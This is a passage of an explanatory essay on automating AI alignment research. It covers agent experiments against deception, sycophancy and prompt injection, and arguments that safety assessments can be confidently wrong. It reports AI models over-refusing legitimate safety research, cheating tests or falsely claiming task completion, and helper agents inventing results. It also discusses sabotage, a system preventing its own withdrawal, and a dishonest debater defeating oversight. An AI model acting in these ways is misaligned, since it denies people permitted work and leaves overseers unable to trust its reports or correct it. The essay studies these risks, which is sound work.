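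The methods worked unevenly on other tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results vanished in production*. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

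Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of eliciting these preferences was too crude, and they tried only one. They may be right, but so far the agents have solved a small-scale version of the problem and have not improved the training of a real product.

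### Ten failures with ready-made tests

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the weak-teacher experiment, extended the work from one problem to ten. Their agents tried to train failures out of small models, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else).

Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in a loop. Each of the five read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before training anything, so that it could not adjust the explanation to fit the result. A separate copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied its answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained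 the model and got a score from an evaluator it could not inspect. The result went onto a forum that all five could read. Each agent then started a fresh session with a memory file of what it had tried.

The score for each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. A method that raises a model from 40% to 85% closes 45 of 60 points, so it scores 75%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one of them. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

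Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They closed 82% of it on deception. Sycophancy was much harder, and in a separate comparison the complete set-up closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark that used new material but tested the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, for example, and the hidden test for deception covers only the kind that the agents had worked on. The methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, two groups of 12 agents spent a week each on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures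 together.

Then came simulated conversations, run with an auditing tool called Petri. One AI invents a situation meant to provoke the failure and talks to the model for up to five turns, and another rates the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The agents' methods improved the ratings on almost every failure. On two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard:

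| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In a prompt injection failure, the model obeys instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the benefit. The winning method for deception also left the model with a rating of 5.7, which is far from honest. Four methods tested on two failures are too few to show why the gains level off. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the models may have been too small to behave much better.

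When a team optimised for a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The method closed only 2% of the gap on a second test of the same failure, and on a third the model got worse (−12%). The problem would have looked mostly solved from the first test alone.

The training also lowered scores for following instructions with all ten winning methods, and on five failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. A company would hesitate to release a chatbot that lied less but followed users' instructions less well. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but the samples were small, so a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Chen and colleagues say this check rules out a collapse but does not certify that nothing changed.

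Monitors flagged 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

Chen and colleagues' paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* when Anthropic announced the work on 28 August 2026. They have since changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers have already described well enough to test for. This fits the scope given in the paper, where the results cover failures measurable by public benchmarks or automated audits and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

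### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for training methods, covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

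On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, taking the lead after 6.4 hours on average. The paper does not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it.

The scoring disadvantaged people who had only one attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One badly chosen setting could reduce a score to zero, and a researcher who could see the score might have fixed that setting within an afternoon. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. The comparison therefore shows that searching with feedback works better than proposing ideas without it, and that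 agents can search a great deal. It does not test whether agents would outperform people who were also allowed to search.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own unpressured answers as the target. The agents' method adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. The model must accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it cannot succeed by contradicting everything. This is a useful refinement of a known approach. AI judges rated the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking about as novel as the human ideas.

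Next, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did equally well, so Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need experienced researchers to tell them where to begin, at least on this kind of problem. But all the agents had read the same survey of the literature, which may have contained most of what such researchers would have told them.

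Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their agents did better when each began from its own, deliberately vague direction. Agents left to choose for themselves settled on a few familiar approaches and scored lower. In Chen and colleagues' runs on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the agents converged within about 20 methods. Whether human guidance helps may depend on how well the literature covers the problem, but neither experiment tested that.

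### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The alignment MVP is supposed to help align systems more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to train the ten failures out of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. The early Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI.

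Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit covering all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. That set had about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3, a well-known open training recipe, uses about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

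The trial shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when it gets feedback from an automatic audit. It does not establish that a few thousand examples written over a weekend could replace months of alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covers only ten failures, whereas a released model has to behave well in situations that nobody listed. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive the heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) that models go through for other tasks.

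### Research questions without a score

The agents in Wen and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments did not have to make the decisions that come before a score exists, such as whether weak supervision is worth studying or what deception is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents on such decisions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

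They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which bears on alignment. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table differ in character from the data a model was trained on. Only the first is close to safety research, because the second concerns reliability in ordinary machine learning.

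An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credits for chips, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The researchers gave it no hints about promising approaches and stepped in only for practical matters, such as fixing a software fault, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable draft.

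The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their co-authors for predictions before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The papers failed as research. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal existed.

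Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests came out negative, and moved on to less interesting ones. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent started over later, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

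AI reviewers had pointed out most of the faults. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all roughly equal weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which left the paper honest but with little content.

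Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to mislead the reviewers. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. The persona agent also produced a minor finding that interested the original authors. Models trained on narrowly harmful answers sometimes start to misbehave in general, and the agent found that imitating only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

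Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. No human team attempted either question in the same six days, so it is unclear how much the short deadline contributed to the failure, though the unspent budgets suggest that more time would have changed little. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. To check whether the set-up had caused the failure, the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found better data but again made no novel contribution, and it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing.

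### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Kirgis and colleagues, so the model alone cannot explain why some agents succeeded and others failed. The tasks differed in several ways, all of which favoured the agents in the first two experiments.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Problem, data and measure | Failures, benchmarks and a fixed research loop | The research question |
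| Feedback during the work | A score for every submission | A score for every trained model | Written criticism from AI reviewers |
| What people counted | The best method found | The best of about 150 methods per failure | One finished paper per run |
| Standard for success | Beating known methods | Beating the untrained model and human ideas | Acceptance at a top conference |

A score is most helpful after an idea has failed. If one training method closes 12% of a gap and the next closes 19%, the agent knows which to build on without having to understand why it did better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score, so they had to work out whether a negative result meant that the hypothesis was wrong, the data were poor or the test was too small. They kept concluding that the hypothesis was wrong when poor data or a small test was the more likely explanation. A human supervisor would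 probably have told them early on to get better data.

Counting only the best attempt also makes agents that were given a score look better than they are. Most of the methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment were mediocre, but this did no harm because the leaderboard discarded them automatically. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent itself had to notice that its approach was mediocre and discard it.

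The standards differed too. Conference reviewers look for new ideas, and Chen and colleagues' winning methods mostly recombined published ones, so the same reviewers might have rated them poorly. For a company that wants its model to lie less, an unoriginal method that works is still a success, and a large amount of useful safety work may be of this kind.

Kirgis and colleagues' result could also become outdated quickly. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's ability to do advanced AI research, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models on more papers. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), published the same summer, supports their result with a larger sample. It covers seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and concludes that current agents behave "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous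 researchers".

### Deciding what to study

Later experiments have looked more closely at the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell better proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the resulting preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

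With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so this test can barely distinguish it from random guessing. The human figure also calls for some caution, because even on pairs chosen for strong opinions, experts would disagree with the consensus almost a quarter of the time, and experts who agree may still be wrong about which research will turn out useful. A reader commenting under *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

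*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) examines what people contribute when they work with research agents to create new benchmarks. It found that people still played a pivotal part, above all in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human ideas, but they were looking for training methods after people had chosen the benchmarks, whereas here the benchmark itself was the product. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, people are still most needed to design the evaluations that the agents' successes depend on.

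The evidence is even thinner for conceptual safety research. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) provides data for improving AI's answers to questions that experiments cannot settle, including many in philosophy. The ratings could give agents something like a score in this area, though it would only be as good as the raters' judgement. None of these experiments shows an agent making progress on a conceptual alignment problem that researchers then accepted and built on.

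Agents may also refuse to do safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage such research while working as coding assistants inside an imagined AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Safety work can involve writing harmful prompts or training a model to misbehave, and an assistant trained to avoid such things may refuse a legitimate request. These are older models, and a company can presumably train its models not to refuse this work, but research time is lost when they do.

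### How much labour the scored problems can use

Chen and colleagues' results support the Absorption premise, but only up to a point. At 240 agent-hours per project, the foundation's million hours would be enough for more than 400 projects on each of the ten failures. Hardly anyone would want that many, because a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner in the deception audit. Much more labour would be useful only if there were many more failures to work on, each with good tests.

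Those tests take human work. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to. Each failure needed several benchmarks, and for some failures they could find no separate benchmark to hold back, so they split an existing one. *ReSI* (2026) takes a step towards automating more of this work. Its system looks for weaknesses in a particular model, develops training against them and keeps an update only if it passes a fixed set of checks, which people still have to choose.

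Failures that nobody has described yet are a harder problem, because agents have nothing to optimise against. Chen and colleagues suggest using the record of earlier AI generations to train a model to predict the next generation's failures. They also expect that some serious failures will appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Half an hour of training and a quick test would not reveal these, so each attempt would take far longer, and progress on alignment could fall behind progress on capabilities even with plenty of agents.

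The evidence for the Checking premise is more mixed. Where several independent tests existed, people could tell real improvements from false ones. They found that a method that closed 71% of the gap on one benchmark was useless on others, and that a method that worked on small models had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. In each case a further test revealed the fault, and a company without that test would have believed the first result.

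Kirgis and colleagues had no such test, but their reviewers could easily judge the agents' papers because the papers were plainly bad. One of the automated reviewing tools, however, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. If an agent chose its data more carefully and wrote more clearly, but still drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, the error would be much harder to catch.

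## Convincing research that is wrong

The papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents did no harm because the reviewers could see that they were bad. The danger to the Checking premise is wrong research that people believe. Bowkis and colleagues, a group at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI agents could produce a large body of alignment research that survives careful review, indicates that the next AI system is safe, and is catastrophically mistaken. Their argument assumes that no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

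### From proxies to a false verdict

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. The current agent and human researchers together study how to align the next one, and their work ends in an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, from all the evidence, of how likely the next agent is to be safe, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a goal of its own. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company puts the new agent to work, including on the assessment of its successor.

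The estimated probability that a new agent is unsafe must be calibrated as well as low, meaning that about one in a hundred systems given an estimate of 1% should be unsafe. If the agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent. An early mistake can therefore undermine every later assessment.

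Such a programme can fail in a way that people notice. They may look for a method of aligning the next system and not find one, but then they know that they have failed and can refrain from building it. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues concerns a failure that looks like success:

1. People can judge the safety of an advanced AI only through proxies.
2. Judging what the proxies show is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
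3. So the research, and the overall assessment built on it, will contain errors that survive review.
4. A false verdict of "safe" may lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

Few people dispute the first step, because a direct test would be too dangerous. But Carlsmith doubts that much follows from it. He says he doesn't need to hand a man called Bob a butcher's knife to be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. Scientists often predict cases they have never observed, so a critic has to explain why predictions about advanced AI in particular should fail. One explanation, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that an advanced system might interfere with the tests. Another is that our confidence in Bob draws on long experience of people with knives within reach, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems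 more capable than people.

The second step depends on reviewers' mistakes being systematic. Adding reviewers would tend to cancel out random mistakes, but if the reviewers all lean the same way, it only makes the company surer of the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They recovered because experiments could refute their mistakes, whereas psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected theirs less well.

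Carlsmith has a more hopeful view of the history of science, but he explains its successes in the same way. The disagreement is about whether alignment experiments refute mistakes the way physics experiments do. They can refute a claim about how a model behaves in a test. It is less clear whether they can refute a claim about how a much stronger model will behave outside the test, and a safety assessment depends on such claims.

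The third step of the argument is that an agent trained on people's flawed judgements of research will learn to make mistakes that those people are unlikely to notice when they review its work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already make many errors on hard tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But these tasks were designed to be extreme, and the companies caught the errors, whereas the argument depends on errors that nobody catches. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to measuring such errors, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

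The fourth step depends on how powerful the system is. If a company wrongly declares an ordinary chatbot safe, it can withdraw the chatbot after the first bad incident. A more powerful system might be able to prevent its own withdrawal. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that the field does not get "exactly one shot", because current models provide some evidence. But he thinks systems far beyond human ability may behave differently, and that people would then have to understand the difference in advance.

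### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may catch fewer of the errors in research done by AIs than in human research.

Training on human feedback selects for research that looks right to the people who judge it, so where they judge poorly, it selects for errors they miss. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from the board game Go. A program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength soon learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Human reviewers of AI research may be like the fixed opponent, and there may be no stronger reviewer to test the research.

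Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model being tested could work out from the name that it was taking a test. A reviewer might notice that problem. But models can also recognise the author of a text from very subtle clues, so the agent's writing style alone might reveal the test, and a reviewer would not normally check for that.

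A third reason is that agents with the same weights, data and training will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company trained all its agents with one reward model (an AI that scores answers during training) that overrated tidy results. An agent would then be too ready to believe a tidy experiment, and so would any agent reviewing it.

Agents also produce far more research than people do, so the total number of errors rises, reviewers hurry, and the papers can depend on one another in many more ways. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Even a reviewer who examined every pair could miss a dependence, because papers can be related as a group when no two of them are. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but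 together they determine the third.

The last reason applies mainly to superintelligence. A solution to the alignment problem may rely on concepts people do not have, or on rules of thumb an AI has learned from enormous amounts of data. For instance, an agent might report that the next system resembles earlier safe systems in some way that nobody can put into words. Reviewers could ask how often such reports had been right, but they could not check the reasoning.

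Bowkis and colleagues offer these as reasons to worry, but they have not measured the effect. They say only that AI research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. Companies can reduce several of these problems by having models from different developers review one another's work, and by looking for more strange mistakes of the kinds they have already found. The selection for convincing errors seems hardest to fix, because more training on the same flawed judgements makes it worse.

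Errors do the most damage in measures of alignment, because all the research that optimises a flawed measure inherits the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to matter more once agents design the measures themselves.

### Ten reassuring studies

A company can also reach a false verdict by wrongly combining studies that are each sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all ten assume the persona selection model. On this theory, a model learns to play many characters, and later training selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers fails.

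An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A new system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and agents carry out ten studies of it. Each study has a 0.8 probability of being reassuring if the system is safe and a 0.4 probability if it is not, and all ten are reassuring.

A reassuring result is twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so each such result doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 1 in 1,025 chance, or about 0.1%, that the system is unsafe.

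Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every study comes out reassuring with probability 0.8 whether the system is safe or not. The probability of ten reassuring results is then

- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if the system is safe, and
- 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216 if it is unsafe.

The risk is 0.0216 / (0.107 + 0.0216), or about 17%. This is about 170 times the risk in the first calculation, which used the same ten results.

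More studies of this kind would hardly help. For *n* reassuring studies, the evidence favours safety by

0.8ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ) = 1 / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2).

As *n* grows, 0.5ⁿ approaches zero and the expression tends to 1/0.2 = 5. The combined evidence can never favour safety by more than 5 to 1, so the risk can never fall below one in six.

| Reassuring studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if a shared assumption may fail |
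|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 4,000 | practically zero | 17% |

The last row is roughly how many projects the foundation could run with its million agent-hours if each were as large as one of Chen and colleagues'. The risk after all of them would be the same as after ten studies, because if the assumption is false, an unsafe system produces the same results as a safe one.

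Discounting each study separately does not solve the problem. A reviewer who allowed for the 20% would calculate that an unsafe system gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so one study would multiply the odds of safety by 0.8/0.48, or 5/3. That figure is correct for any one of the ten studies taken alone. But multiplying all ten figures together would put the odds of safety at about 165 to 1 and the risk at 0.6%, which is still far too low.

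Investigating the assumption would help much more. If other research cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the risk after ten studies would fall to about 2%. A second set of studies that relied on a different assumption would also help. If that assumption also had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the first, the limit would rise to 25 to 1 and the risk could fall to about 4%.

The example slightly overstates the problem, because the studies become completely worthless when the assumption fails. If they kept some of their power to detect danger, further studies would go on reducing the risk, though slowly. The example also understates the problem, because it supposes that someone knows about the assumption and can put a number on it. Bowkis and colleagues say that some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability technique, but others will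 be unknown. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at once.

### Human research has the same faults

Human researchers also share assumptions and try to impress their reviewers, and they would have to rely on the same proxies if they did all the alignment research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and think that safety assessments will contain systematic errors whether people or agents do the fuzzy tasks.

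Carlsmith explains why the same amount of checking may justify less trust in an AI's work than in a human's. People evaluate a result partly by examining it and partly by considering the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, but a superintelligence could do so easily. We usually have good evidence that a colleague writing a paper is trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so its work may need stricter checking.

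An AI might also deliberately undermine the research by hiding flaws in it or holding back its best ideas. Reviewers would then need much higher standards, because a process that catches honest mistakes may not catch deliberate sabotage.

For the foundation, however, the quantity of research may matter more than whether an agent's study is as reliable as a person's. A company with ten reassuring studies by people might hesitate to release a system. With 4,000 studies of the same quality by agents, it might feel sure that the system was safe, although the table shows that the risk could be the same in both cases. Automation can therefore increase false confidence even if agents make no more mistakes than people do.

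### Testing the methods of evaluation first

Carlsmith's main answer to the problem of checking is to automate alignment research in a certain order:

1. Automate empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment.
2. Have the agents run large numbers of experiments on methods for evaluating research.
3. Use the methods that work to automate conceptual research.

For the second step, besides tests with withheld scientific results and planted mistakes, Carlsmith suggests building simple simulated civilisations. Agents would predict what happens next in the simulation, or argue about which policy would work best in it, and researchers would see whether a method of evaluation helped people tell good answers from bad ones. Other experiments would examine how the agents behave in a very wide range of situations, how training changes that behaviour, and what goes on inside them.

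The plan replaces untestable questions with testable ones, but it has two difficulties. The first is that a method may work on questions with known answers and fail on the questions that matter. Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task divided into small pieces and AIs debating each piece for them. Experts judging superhuman research may be in the same position. He replies that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, so the people judging its work would not be so far behind.

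The second difficulty is that the first step already requires judgements that experiments cannot check. People must judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment and how strong the evidence from ten such results is when combined. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because people have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He is still hopeful that they could do this, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people are good enough at such judgements. The example of the ten studies suggests one way people could get the estimate badly wrong even if every experiment was sound.

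The experiments are worth running despite both difficulties. People can check an experiment on evaluation methods about as easily as any other alignment experiment, and if a method fails even on planted mistakes, it is useful to know that before anyone relies on it.

### Generalisation from easier tasks

Training agents on human approval is not enough to make them reliable at tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first is to train an agent on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over to the harder one. For example, we might want agents to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Such an experiment is hard to judge, but it is easy to train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that became good at this might learn what makes models honest or dishonest, and so become good at designing new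 experiments.

No one yet knows how to tell whether the agent's skill has carried over to designing experiments. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent has only learned to predict a faulty test. To check its skill directly, people would have to judge the experiments it designed, which they could not do well in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues add that the high quality of AI writing is poor evidence that skills carry over in this way. Writing is a fuzzy task, but people judge it well enough to train AI systems on their judgements.

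Carlsmith suggests checking indirectly, by training an AI on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to mark. Researchers could use several levels of difficulty to see whether performance holds up from one to the next, but they would still have to assume that it holds up beyond the last level they can mark.

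Irving and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, disagreed about a similar assumption when both worked at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well when scaled up. Irving trusts generalisation less, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind developed around 2022. The team had trained Sparrow mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it would write extremely racist poems.

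Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and more capable models may well apply a rule about answers to poems too. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but replies that current models still make odd mistakes. He says Claude Fable recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. Two anecdotes do not prove much about superintelligence. But a company that relies on good generalisation has to show, before it can observe the system it is worried about, that the system will generalise well.

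Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over. The other is to get better at judging the hard task itself.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, the other alternative that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, aims to make people better at judging the hard task. Most versions divide a difficult question into easier ones, have people answer those, and combine the answers. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new system. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody knows how far this is true of alignment research.

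They think that combining the answers is another unsolved problem. In the standard form of debate, the AI systems break a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct, so a judge may need to check only one disputed step. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another. Even if scalable oversight led the judge to the right figure for each of the ten studies, the judge could still combine them into a risk of 0.6% when the true risk was 17%.

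Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering, where safety analysts use Bayesian networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also propose that agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information, so that people have much less to read. Researchers could score these studies by whether another agent can predict the original papers' conclusions from them. It would be simpler to have an agent choose the most important existing papers, but the selection would then depend entirely on the agent's judgement of what is important.

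Debate has another problem, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about the answers to physics problems, before a judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but then found one she could not prevent. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw, without either debater knowing where it was. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the other would ask why nobody could point to the mistake.

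Irving says there is still no good solution to this problem, and that it could affect any form of scalable oversight. Experiments with current models cannot show how serious it is. People can debate for hours and make hundreds of points, whereas the accuracy of today's models declines after a few turns. A method could do well in these experiments only because the models are too weak to produce the arguments that would defeat it.

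Irving has nevertheless decided to rely heavily on automation. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that he and others announced in June 2026, plans to use agents for both mathematical theory and experiments, so that researchers have two ways to detect false progress. This resembles the second set of studies in the worked example, because a proof and an experiment are less likely to depend on the same assumption. But Resolution's founders say that their theories will describe simplified cases, so even a formal proof will not justify full confidence. They also say that they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AIs are not scheming. Two of them helped to write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so they know the objections well, but they think automation is worth the risk.

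### When more research is worse than none

Safety research can change both how dangerous the next system is and how dangerous people think it is. Extra research does harm when it raises confidence more than safety and someone acts on the unwarranted confidence. Suppose a company will release a system only if it puts the risk below 5%. Before the ten studies, it puts the risk at 50% and holds the system back. It then treats the studies as independent, lowers its estimate to 0.1% and releases the system. The real risk is 17%, so the company would have done better without the studies.

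If the company had calculated the risk correctly, it would have got 17% and withheld the system. The studies would then have been mostly wasted, though they might have shown the company which assumption to examine next. Research is also wasted rather than harmful when reviewers catch its errors or when nobody's decision depends on it.

Too much confidence does not always lead to harm. If the agents had also found a better training method that reduced the real risk to 2%, the company would have been right, by its own standard, to release the system, even though it believed the risk was only 0.1%. If the company was going to release the system whatever the studies showed, false reassurance would not have changed its decision, and any real improvement in safety would have been a gain.

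The danger therefore comes mainly from research that reaches the conclusion a company needs before a release. When an agent reports a failure, people can often repeat the test and see the failure for themselves, and a false alarm usually wastes only time. A report that an agent looked for failures and found none is harder to assess, because its value depends on whether the search would have found any that existed.

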